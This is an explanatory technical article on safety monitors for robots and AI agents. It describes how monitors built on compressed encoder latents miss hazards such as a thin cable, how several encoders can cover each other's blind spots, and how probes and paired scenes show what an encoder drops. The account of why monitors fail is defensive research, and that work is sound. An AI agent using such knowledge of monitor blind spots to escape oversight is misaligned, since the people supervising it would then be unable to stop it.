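# Monitoring AI agents with several encoders so that a hazard one discards is caught by another

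## Why a monitor can miss a hazard its encoder discards

Multi-encoder monitoring is a proposed safeguard for robots and other AI agents that act on a compressed version of their sensor data. A monitor is a program that runs beside such an agent and raises an alarm when something seems wrong, so that the agent can stop or a person can take over. Reusing the agent's compressed data is convenient, but the monitor will then miss a hazard if the compression removed the one detail that reveals it. The safeguard gives the monitor at least one other source that loses different information, in the hope that a hazard missing from one source is still present in another.

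### Encoders, latents and world models

An encoder is a neural network that turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a list of numbers called a latent. The rest of the system uses the latent in place of the observation. A world model predicts what the agent will observe next, usually by predicting the next latent from the current one and the agent's action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

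An encoder's designers choose how much of the frame its latent keeps. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, arranges world models on a spectrum, from those that must reconstruct every pixel to those that keep only what is relevant to a task, and argues that a good latent keeps what its task requires and drops what interferes. Kim adds that a latent can be sufficient for prediction and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action. Warning of danger is another task, which the people who trained the encoder may never have considered.

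At each step, a world model predicts a latent ẑ, and the encoder then produces a latent z from the real observation. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the distance between them, e = ‖z − ẑ‖, as a running measure of how far to trust the model, and make their robot's safety filter more cautious as e grows. A prediction-error monitor simply raises an alarm when e passes a threshold.

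### A monitor on a real robot

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the arms from more than 7,000 miles away, and the main failure was a dropped cable.

Their encoder was NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained video autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress frames and rebuild them. They trained a small world model on its latents, with about 570,000 adjustable parameters, using only successful runs. The model takes in a short history of gripper-camera latents, joint readings and motor commands, and outputs a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, for each number in the next latent. The main alarm score, which the team calls uncertainty, is the average of those standard deviations.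 It should be low when the robot is doing something familiar. They also tested prediction error, computed between latents as above.

They smoothed each run's scores over time and flagged the run if its highest smoothed score passed a threshold. They set the threshold using successful runs held back from training, aiming to leave about 85% of normal runs unflagged. The test set had 7 successful and 9 failed runs, and the results below are averages over 32 ways of splitting the held-back successful runs between setting the threshold and testing it.

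| Alarm score | Successful runs passed | Failed runs flagged | All runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Likelihood under a separate density model | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

With nine failures, a single run changes the result by 11 percentage points, so the order of the top three rows could easily change on new data. The gap between those rows and the autoencoder baseline is wide enough to be more reliable.

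In a simulated pushing task, uncertainty also tended to rise when the team recoloured the object or changed its friction. Such changes clearly affect the latents or the object's motion. The experiments don't cover changes that affect neither, and Ward and colleagues list this among their limitations, writing that the method "inherits currently unknown biases from the pretrained tokenizer".

### Encoders that drop detail on purpose

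An autoencoder such as Cosmos at least has to rebuild the picture, which gives it some reason to keep whatever is visible. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, have no such duty. A JEPA trains an encoder f and a predictor g together, and Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write its loss as

E‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR,

where xₜ is the observation at time t and R is a penalty, with weight λ, that stops the encoder from giving every input the same latent. The encoder appears on both sides of the subtraction, so training can reduce the error either by improving the predictor or by removing from the latent whatever the predictor gets wrong. Detail that nobody could predict, such as the flicker of leaves, is the obvious thing to remove. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, describes this as intentional,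 and as the source of the method's scalability and its robustness to irrelevant texture. The same study shows the encoder dropping a feature that determines the agent's reward.

Levy and colleagues prove that the objective selects sets of features, so a feature with an unpredictable future can still stay in the latent if it helps to predict others. For example, a traffic light changes unpredictably, but its colour helps to predict whether the cyclist beside it will move. JEPAs are also biased towards slowly changing features. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) found that JEPAs ignore unpredictable noise well but fail when the scene contains slowly changing features. They suggest that a driving model might represent the clouds and neglect the traffic.

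### A thin cable across a doorway

Suppose a robot is about to drive through a doorway. In one scene the way is clear. In the other a thin cable hangs across it, a few pixels wide in the camera image, and everything else is the same. The cable is the hazard detail, the part of the observation that separates the dangerous scene from the safe one. Now suppose the encoder gives both images the same latent:

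f(cable) = f(no cable).

The encoder is then invariant to the cable, so the cable is in the encoder's blind spot, which is the set of hazard details that don't change its latent.

The prediction-error monitor computes ‖f(x) − ẑ‖. The encoder gives the clear doorway and the blocked one the same latent, f(x). If the earlier frames also had equal latents and the robot has made the same movements, ẑ is the same in both scenes, and so is the error. Any threshold low enough to trigger the alarm at the blocked doorway also triggers it at the clear one. A better predictor changes ẑ equally in both scenes. An uncertainty score or a classifier that reads only the latent can't distinguish the scenes either, even if the classifier was trained on a thousand labelled photographs of cables. The operator must therefore stop the robot at every such doorway or at none.

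Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for any rule that takes the latent and the proposed action as its inputs, which they say includes monitors of model error. They also tested it in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a maze with a block in it. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block sits, so that the same push is dangerous in one and safe in the other. The world model's latents for the two scenes in each pair were nearly identical. A safety filter trained on those latents failed to distinguish the scenes in any pair, refusing the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowing it in both scenes of the other 116.

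A monitor can have a low overall miss rate and still miss many of the hazards its encoder discards. In the same experiment, Mootz and colleagues set the filter to let through about 2% of hazards, and it let through 1.8% on test data. But it let through 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The overall rate stayed low because the filter missed a far smaller share of the hazards that remained visible in the latent, such as the maze walls.

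Some of an encoder's invariances are harmless. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives a toy case in which the world has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. If the safety margin is 1 − x₁, discarding x₂ does not affect it. If the margin is (1 − x₁) − ℓx₂, with ℓ positive, one latent can represent both safe and unsafe states, and a guarantee based on the latent has to assume the least safe of those states. The colour of the door frame is like x₂ in the first case, and the cable is like x₂ in the second.

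This problem is older than world models. Researchers who wanted image classifiers to recognise unfamiliar inputs called it feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes a network that maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same features, so the model is confident about both. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), this collapse makes it impossible to detect the unfamiliar images from those features.

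Only testing can show whether a particular encoder would lose a particular cable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists thin obstacles among the small but decisive details that heavy abstraction may discard. A JEPA tends to discard what is unpredictable, but a cable that hangs still is easy to predict from one frame to the next. If a JEPA did lose the cable, a more likely cause would be lack of room in the latent.

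The equality also has to hold for everything the monitor reads. Ward's monitor reads joint readings and motor commands as well as images. A technician who sees the cable will steer around it, which changes the commands. An autonomous agent that steers by the same latent issues the same commands whether or not the cable is there, and the joint readings change only once the robot hits it.

### Three forms of the hedge

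**Several encoders on one image.** The camera recorded the cable, so a different encoder may keep it. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) proposed an early version of this approach, which combines the decisions of detectors built on several pretrained models to catch what a single one misses. In *TMUAD* (2025), a system for finding faulty objects in photographs, the encoder DINOv2 was better at detecting small anomalies and CLIP was better at large ones. On one benchmark, the two together scored 78.9 on a 100-point measure of how well faulty and normal images separate, compared with 74.8 and 76.0 when used individually.

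*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case. It describes a network trained to classify slides of colon tissue. Every training image was a slide, so training did not reward the network for encoding that an image was a slide. A detector using the network's features was poor at flagging street numbers and household textures as foreign, with a false-positive rate of 61.2% at a fixed detection rate of 95%. Adding a filter that uses unmodified DINOv2 features reduced the false-positive rate to 0.7%. DINOv2 could not have replaced the tissue network, because its false-positive rate on unfamiliar kinds of colon tissue was 67.4%, against 39.0% for the tissue network.

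Mootz and colleagues built the multi-encoder setup closest to an agent's monitor. They added a second, small encoder alongside the world model, trained it only on labels of safe and unsafe outcomes, and gave it the same observations. A filter on this encoder's latent distinguished 86% of the scene pairs and blocked 16.1% of safe actions, while the filter on the world model's latent blocked 30.2%. The gain depended on labelled collisions with blocks, and an encoder that learned about danger from blocks and walls might well fail to encode a cable.

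No encoder can recover what the observation lacks. If the doorway is dark, or the door frame hides the cable from the camera, the image is the same with or without the cable, and adding encoders doesn't help. Detecting the cable takes another measurement, from a different view or sensor. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter meant to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The colour-only model rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one, but this happened only once when a touch sensor was added.

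Extra cameras are common in robotics, and *RoboMonitor* (2026), which reports failures while a robot works, learns from several at once. But a second camera protects less than it seems to if it feeds the same encoder. Ward's monitor has views from both grippers, and both pass through Cosmos. The second view helps if the cable is hidden or tiny in the first, but not if Cosmos loses thin lines regardless of the angle.

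A designer can add a **side channel** that stores what the main encoder leaves out, anything from a few learned features to the raw video, rather than rely on another encoder to keep the cable. The closest existing components come from image generation. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) adds a small residual encoder to a frozen DINOv3, an encoder that keeps the gist of a picture but loses colour and fine detail, and joins the two outputs. *DecQ* (2026) recovers detail from the intermediate layers of a frozen encoder without processing the image a second time. This raises the fidelity of reconstructed pictures from 19.13 to 22.76 decibels (higher is closer to the original). Both systems show that the detail can be kept, but neither raises alarms, so a monitor would still have to find the cable in that detail.

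### How this differs from an ordinary ensemble

Engineers have long trained the same network several times from different random starting points and averaged the results, or treated disagreement between the copies as a warning. This works against errors that vary from copy to copy. But if the objective and data made the first copy drop the cable, other copies trained with the same objective and data will probably drop it too. The copies then agree, and their agreement is taken as confidence. This happened with Pendharkar's encoders, where all three training runs of the basic JEPA left the crucial feature close to unreadable.

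For encoders f₁ to fₖ, the combined latent is the same for the two scenes only if fᵢ(cable) = fᵢ(no cable) for every i. Using several encoders therefore helps only if at least one encoder's outputs for the two scenes differ by more than ordinary variation, and the alarm responds to that encoder. Retraining gives no particular reason to expect this.

Encoders with different architectures may still miss the same hazards. Yang and colleagues took two different pretrained networks, a ResNet and a DINOv2, and trained both further on the same narrow classification tasks. With the same nearest-neighbour detector on top, their false-positive rates on foreign images averaged 25.8% and 25.4%. The rate was 0.9% for a DINOv2 without the further training. Training on the same tasks had removed much of what both networks needed to recognise a foreign image. Unrelated encoders may also share misses for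 less visible reasons.

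## Finding out what an encoder has dropped

Before adding a second encoder, a builder needs to know what the first one loses. The people who trained it can rarely say, because they chose an objective and a dataset and left the rest to the training. The builder has to find out by experiment, in four steps:

1. List the hazards the monitor must catch, and check that each one shows up in the sensor data.
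2. For each hazard, build pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard detail.
3. Train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of scene apart from their frozen latents.
4. Run the finished monitor on the same pairs and see whether its alarm score moves.

A probe alone is not enough, because a detail can be easy to read from the latent and still leave the alarm unchanged. The probe is trained with labels to detect one named detail, while an alarm score usually measures something more general, such as surprise.

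### Building the paired scenes

A useful list describes each hazard specifically enough to test. A person can set up and photograph "a cable at chest height, one to five metres away, against a dark wall", but "obstacles" is too broad. The sensor data is checked first because this can make the rest of the work unnecessary. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a hot plate, and the colour camera showed the burn only after the robot had left it. They measured such gaps before looking at any latent, by estimating I(Y;X)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label Y that the observation X removes. If that fraction is near zero, the fault lies in the camera.

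Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, offer a good model for the pairs. In a driving simulator, they rendered the same street with and without a stationary obstacle in the lane, keeping the camera views and the car's recent motion the same. They used six kinds of obstacle, placed 8 to 30 metres ahead. At a real doorway, a tester can put a camera on a tripod and photograph the scene with a cable hung up and again with it taken down. The tester also needs several photographs of each unchanged scene, because sensor noise and small changes in light move the latent a little even when nothing in the scene has changed.

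When pairs are made by editing images, the edit may leave traces that a probe learns instead of the hazard. Cercola and colleagues similarly worried that an inserted car might look out of place. They repeated one test with a car already in the recording and changed only whether it stopped.

A small distance between f(cable) and f(no cable) does not necessarily mean the encoder has dropped the cable, because a small shift can still be consistent enough for a classifier to detect. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) shifted the hue of whole videos and measured how far the latents of V-JEPA 2, a large JEPA video encoder, moved. The latents moved about 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos at the first layer and about 8% at the last. Yet 97.7% of the time, a linear classifier reading an intermediate layer still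 identified which of four appearance settings a clip had.

### Training the probe

A linear probe computes w·z + b from the latent z and predicts "cable" when the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b while the encoder stays frozen. If half the photographs show a cable, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. All the photographs of one doorway must go either into training or into testing. Otherwise the probe can memorise the doorway, and its accuracy won't measure how well it detects cables elsewhere.

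*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a latent can hold so many overlapping features that a linear probe fails on one that is present. It is therefore worth also training a small nonlinear network on the same latents. If both fail with plenty of data, the detail is either gone or so hard to extract that a monitor is unlikely to recover it, and the difference matters little to the builder.

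Some teams also train a decoder, a network that turns latents back into pictures, to check quickly what information survives. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used one on LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model that learns from pixels. The decoded pictures were recognisable, so a complete loss of visual information was unlikely to be the cause of the robot's control failures. This method checks the scene as a whole and can miss the loss of a small detail. A cable a few pixels wide contributes almost nothing to a picture's similarity score, and a decoder trained mostly on clear doorways may draw a clear doorway whatever the latent contains. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, pictures decoded from predicted latents kept the layout of a robot-arm scene but lost finer details such as the angle of the gripper.

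### A feature that decides the reward

Pendharkar's study of what a JEPA drops is the most controlled. Each observation is a greyscale image of 12×12 pixels. A 3×3 patch in one corner has one of two values, and the rest is moving stripes that a model can predict exactly. Pendharkar separately varies whether the patch is controllable, meaning that the agent's action changes it, and whether it is relevant, meaning that it determines which action earns a reward. A patch that is relevant but not controllable is like a traffic light, which a driver can't change but has to obey.

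Pendharkar also added a parameter, p, to separate relevance from predictability. It is the probability that an uncontrollable patch keeps its value from one step to the next. At p = 0.5 every step is a coin flip, and at p = 1 the patch never changes. A relevant patch determines the reward whatever the value of p, so if the encoder drops it at p = 0.5, the reason can't be that it was irrelevant.

The main experiments used p = 0.5 and trained the same encoder architecture three times with each of six objectives. The table gives the average accuracy of linear probes for five of the objectives. Pendharkar counted a feature as kept if probe accuracy was 0.75 or above.

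| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Basic JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA whose predictor receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with an added term for controllable features | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
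| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The sixth objective, which trains the encoder to infer the agent's action, scored 0.52 on the uncontrollable, relevant patch when the actions were random. So every predictive objective without reward labels left that patch close to unreadable. Reconstruction kept that patch and everything else in the image. Training with reward labels, which Pendharkar calls reward grounding, kept the two relevant patches and dropped the two irrelevant ones. The 0.67 in the fourth row averages one run that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

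Two further measurements rule out simple explanations. The basic JEPA's latents had an effective rank of about 40, which means they varied in roughly 40 independent directions, so the encoder had not collapsed to a constant output. Too small a latent was not the cause either, since probe accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 when Pendharkar widened the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024, about seven times the image's 144 pixels.

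Reward grounding needed few labels. With rewards attached to 2% of the 20,000 training transitions, probe accuracy reached 0.77, just over the threshold, and with 5% it reached 1.00. But these labels were unusually informative, because the patch determined the reward at every step. A cable appears in very few of a robot's training frames, so a random 2% of those frames might contain no cable.

Pendharkar's explanation, that the objective drops what it can't predict, doesn't account for every result in the table. When the patch is controllable and the predictor receives the action, the patch's next value is predictable, but that JEPA still dropped it. In a second environment, the basic JEPA scored 0.61 at p = 0.5 and 1.00 at p = 1. The patch never changes at p = 1, so raising p makes the patch both more predictable and slower to change. The known bias of JEPAs towards slow features may explain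 these results at least as well as predictability does.

These experiments used tiny synthetic worlds, with images of 12×12 and 32×32 pixels. Pendharkar didn't test large pretrained encoders or robots, or estimate how often natural video produces the same failure. The study shows that the failure exists and that having a varied or wide latent doesn't prevent it.

### The missing ball

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in LeWorldModel. In the simulation, a white ball bounces around by itself, and a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without touching the white one. Across many pairs of frames, the team compared the distance between the latents with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and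 −0.0008 for the red.

Probes confirmed that the encoder had dropped the red ball's position. A linear probe's estimates from the latent had a correlation of 0.997 with the true position for the white ball but only 0.16 for the red ball. A nonlinear probe did no better on the red ball, at 0.06. The penalty that prevents collapse had worked as intended, since it only requires the latents to vary, and the white ball alone supplied enough variation. Planning with this model succeeded in 1.1% of episodes. When the team added a small network during training to recover both balls' bounding boxes from the latent, the red ball's position became readable and success rose to 92.4%.

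Here the encoder lost the object that the agent controls and kept the one it doesn't, so whether the agent controls an object is no guide to whether an encoder will keep it. With six white balls in place of one, the linear probe's correlation for the white balls fell to 0.18, so a hazard needs testing in scenes as crowded as the ones where the robot will meet it. Retraining to recover one object can also make another harder to read. In a version with three white balls, the bounding-box training made the red ball readable but reduced the correlation for the white ones from 0.91 to 0.86. The builder therefore has to rerun every probe after retraining, including the ones that passed before.

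The same team probed LeWorldModel in a scene where a robot arm handles a cube. The probes recovered the cube's location almost perfectly but no information about its rotation around the vertical axis. The image itself may not determine the rotation, because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the encoder may not have discarded it. Anyone who gets a result like this should run the check on the sensor data before replacing the encoder.

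### Latent size as a guide

Encoders differ widely in how many numbers they keep. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. According to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the small version of DINOv2 produces 98,304 numbers (384 for each patch in a 16×16 grid), while LeWorldModel produces 192.

The smaller latent's 192 numbers can be enough to describe a scene with few moving parts. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, *LeWorldModel* compared its model's latents with those of DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2. A nonlinear probe recovered the block's angle with a correlation of 0.990 from LeWorldModel and 0.995 from DINO-WM. In a task with two rooms, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latents with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect.

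A large latent can still lack a given detail. DINOv2's latent contains 98,304 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up more memory than the image they came from. But DINOv2 is trained to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, and *Latent Safety Filters* notes that such an objective need not preserve information about safety. A latent's size limits how much an encoder can keep, so a very small latent is suspect in a cluttered building. Within that limit, what the encoder keeps depends on its training objective and data.

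### Hazards nobody listed

Probes only test for hazards that somebody thought of. To find others, a builder can search for scenes that the encoder represents almost identically and check whether any differ in how dangerous they are. *Latent Safety Filters* tries this on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must not run off its track. The study trained 60 small encoders, half with an extra term that rewards keeping the cart's position readable. It then compared the true safety of states with nearly identical latents, on a scale from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at the edge.

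For the ordinary encoders, the estimated safety gap between confused states had a median of 0.80. In some of the worst pairs, one cart was near the centre and the other was about three-quarters of the way to the edge. For the encoders with the extra term, the median gap was 0.03, and the two groups' gaps did not overlap. Their prediction errors overlapped heavily, and the average error was higher for the encoders that kept the position, so a low prediction error is poor evidence that an encoder keeps what matters for safety. However, the search needs a record of how safe each state really was, which is available from a simulator but not from a camera.

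Another method works backwards from the network's output to the images that share it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues did this for image classifiers. They built a network that can run in reverse and divided its final output into the class scores and a remainder that the classifier ignores. They joined the class scores of one image to the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. Gradient descent produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet, so the reversible design wasn't the cause.

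Jacobsen and colleagues called this excessive invariance. They traced it to the standard training loss, which doesn't train a classifier to use every feature relevant to the class once a few of them predict the label well. The same kind of search can show what an encoder ignores, or compare what two encoders ignore, but its images are artificial and may look like nothing a robot would encounter.

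### Testing the alarm itself

Suppose the probe succeeds, so the cable is in the latent. The alarm can still miss it, for two reasons.

A prediction-error monitor detects what the predictor failed to predict, so it can miss a predictable hazard. If the cable was already visible in the earlier frames, a good predictor will include it in its prediction of the next one, and the error will stay low while the robot drives into it.

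Even a surprising cable can get lost in the sum. Suppose it comes into view suddenly and shifts the latent by 3 units in one direction, and that the predictor's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit in each of d directions. A probe that reads the right direction sees a shift of three standard deviations, and would rank a random cable scene above a random safe one about 98% of the time. The squared prediction error, by contrast, adds up all d directions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum in a safe scene has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), and the cable raises its mean by 9:

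- For d = 192, √(2d) is about 20, so the alarm score rises by less than half a standard deviation.
- For d = 98,304, √(2d) is about 443, so it rises by about 2% of a standard deviation.

The figures are only illustrative, because real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, but they show how a large, detailed latent can make a prediction-error alarm less sensitive to a small hazard.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) makes a related criticism of benchmarks that average a model's surprise over a whole scene. The average doesn't show whether the model reacted to the event of interest or to something else in view, so the study marks where and when the event is visible and measures error only there. A deployed monitor has no such marks, but its builder can use them during testing to check that a rise in the score comes from the cable.

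The test should run the monitor exactly as it will be used, including its threshold, on both scenes of every pair. The useful results are the share of hazardous scenes flagged, the share of safe scenes flagged, and how much the score differs within each pair relative to its ordinary spread. Crude substitutes for the hazard make the test too easy. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) tested surprise on outdoor robot video by disturbing the motion and appearance of clips. Both of its models classified the disturbed clips so well that the study could not use accuracy to tell the models apart and had to compare the size of the score gap.

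Results for one kind of change may not apply to another. *LeWorldModel* reports that the model's error rose significantly when objects jumped to random places, but not when an object changed colour. Hristov and colleagues, however, found clear responses to colour in the same model, and the size of the response depended on which colour they used. In DINO-WM, a change of hue raised the error about sixteen times as much as giving the predictor the opposite of the action the robot had taken. But the moving scenes in the action test already had a higher error than the still scenes in the colour test, so the total error was higher for the wrong action.

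### When the error follows the wrong thing

Hristov and colleagues then asked whether V-JEPA 2's error can detect impossible events. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings the ball stops at platform height in some clips and keeps falling in others. Falling through the platform and stopping in mid-air over the gap are impossible, so a score that measures impossibility should be higher for the impossible outcome in each setting. The model saw the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the latents of the rest.

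In both settings, the average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. The team set a single threshold on separate clips and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of impossible clips flagged and the share of possible clips passed. It was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. Balanced accuracy was 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% over the platform, so someone who tested only the gap would have thought the monitor worked.

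It is less clear whether the physical information was missing from V-JEPA 2's latents or only from the error. On a different set of possible and impossible events, linear probes told the two apart 57.9% of the time using V-JEPA 2's latents, and 49.2% of the time using those of an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels. This suggests that V-JEPA 2's latents hold some of the information, but not much. The team did not run these probes on the falling-ball clips, so the two results don't show which fault caused the false alarms. The clips also come from one family of rendered scenes, but they are enough to show that an operator can't assume large errors mean physical danger.

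### Three faults and their repairs

A missed hazard that is visible in the sensor data can have one of three causes, and the probe and the alarm test together show which one it is.

| Fault | Probe on the latent | Alarm score | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent lacks the detail | Near chance | Does not move | Another encoder, retraining, or access to the original image |
| The latent has the detail but the alarm doesn't respond | Well above chance | Barely moves | A different alarm on the same latent |
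| The alarm responds but the agent doesn't | Well above chance | Moves | A direct connection from the alarm to the brakes |

Only the fault in the top row is a reason to add more encoders. Telling the three faults apart is worth some effort, because in each case an observer sees only that the robot hits the cable.

When the results are ambiguous, it helps to replace one stage's output with the true value and see whether the failure goes away. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) does this for world models that choose actions. For each starting point, it ranks 300 candidate action sequences by how close the final latent is to the goal, once using the predicted latent and once using the latent of the frame that actually resulted. For LeWorldModel in a task where an arm reaches for a target, the rank correlation with the true physical outcome was 0.46 with predicted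 latents and 0.98 with real ones, so the encoder had kept the necessary information and the predictor had lost it. In a task with a cube, both correlations were near zero, so a better predictor would not have helped.

### Cars that detect an obstacle and hit it

Cercola and colleagues give the clearest example of an agent that fails to act on information its encoder has kept. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. When there was a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's plans ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

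The model's internal representation contained information about the obstacle. A linear probe on the visual features distinguished scenes with and without it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, meaning the probe would rank a random scene with the obstacle above a random scene without it 99.8% of the time. Yet plans ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

Letting the model replan as it approached didn't solve the problem. In 24 reconstructions of real drives, placing a stopped car ahead raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop. In the separate test with a car already in the recording, the model had to brake to avoid the car in 24 scenes. It slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the car in 13 of them.

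The plans depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The written reasoning had even less influence. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

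To check whether the planner could brake, the team gave it the obstacle's exact position and steered each plan towards stopping short of it, without retraining. The share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the remaining cases were all at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The planner could produce a safe stop, and the visual features contained the evidence for one, but the connection between the features and the planner was too weak. Another encoder would have supplied more evidence, but the planner was already making little use of the evidence it had.

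The team then replaced the exact position with an estimate read from the model's own visual features. On streets not used to train the readout, a version that first reduced the features to their mean, maximum and spread triggered for 55% of the obstacles. A version that kept each feature's position in the image triggered for 81%. Both versions used the same encoder, so the difference came from the averaging, which had removed the spatial detail. A probe should therefore use exactly the same features as the alarm. If the alarm uses averaged features, a good probe result on the full grid is only weak evidence that the alarm will work.

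All of these hazards were simulated, and the readouts did not transfer from one simulator to the other. After retraining in the second simulator, they detected vehicles again but had trouble telling a stopped car from one moving ahead in traffic. A passing probe result applies only to the kinds of images and hazards tested, so a new camera or building needs new pairs.

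## Choosing encoders and views that discard different things

When tests show that an encoder has lost a hazard detail the camera recorded, the builder can look for a second encoder that keeps that detail in the kinds of scene where the robot works. Almost any other encoder will differ from the first in some way, but it may not keep the missing detail.

### What a second encoder adds

A monitor that reads two latents confuses two scenes only if both encoders confuse them, so the blind spot of the pair is the overlap between the encoders' blind spots. Suppose the first encoder loses every cable thinner than a centimetre, and the second loses every cable in front of a dark wall. Together they lose only thin cables in front of dark walls. Adding another encoder either shrinks the overlap or leaves it unchanged. This assumes that the monitor keeps both latents whole. If it averages them, two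 scenes can differ in both latents and still have the same average.

Because real latents are rarely exactly equal, it helps to have a measure that comes in degrees. Information theory supplies one, called the chain rule:

I(H; Z₁, Z₂) = I(H; Z₁) + I(H; Z₂ | Z₁).

H is 1 if a randomly drawn scene contains the hazard and 0 if it doesn't, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the two encoders' latents for that scene. The mutual information I(H; Z₁) is the average number of bits by which knowing Z₁ reduces uncertainty about H. The vertical bar means "given", so I(H; Z₂ | Z₁) is the average further reduction from Z₂ when the monitor already has Z₁. This is how much the second encoder adds, and it can be small even if that encoder detects the hazard well on its own.

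Suppose half the doorways in a building have a cable across them, so there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. The doorways come in four equally common kinds, with a light wall, a dark wall, patterned wallpaper or glass behind them, and every latent shows which kind it is. The first encoder keeps the cable except in front of glass. It settles the question for three-quarters of the doorways, so I(H; Z₁) = 0.75. The builder has two candidates for the second encoder:

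- Candidate A also keeps the cable everywhere except in front of glass. It provides 0.75 bits alone and adds nothing to the first encoder.
- Candidate B keeps the cable only in front of glass. It provides 0.25 bits alone and adds all of them, bringing the total to 1 bit.

A builder who compared the candidates only by accuracy would choose A, and the monitor would keep missing every cable in front of glass.

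Probes give a rough estimate of the last term. The builder trains one probe on Z₁ and another on Z₁ and Z₂ joined, then compares their average log loss, in bits, on new doorways. If the loss is 0.30 for the first probe and 0.05 for the second, the second encoder adds about 0.25 bits. The test set should contain as many scenes with the hazard as without it, because if only one doorway in 1,000 has a cable, the total uncertainty is about 0.011 bits and even a perfect encoder seems to add almost nothing.

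### What each training objective tends to keep

Nobody can test every available encoder, but the training objective gives some idea of which ones to try.

| Objective | Examples | What training rewards | Tends to keep | Tends to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-supervised contrastive | CLIP, SigLIP | Matching an image to its caption | Object types, written words | Details that captions leave out |
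| Self-distillation | DINO, DINOv2 | Giving altered copies of an image matching outputs | Colour, visual style | Whatever the alterations change |
| Masked pixel reconstruction | VideoMAEv2 | Filling in hidden patches pixel by pixel | Texture, lighting, background | Details too small to affect the pixel error |
| Latent video prediction | V-JEPA 2 | Predicting the latents of hidden parts of a video | Motion, contact between objects | Surface appearance, unpredictable detail |
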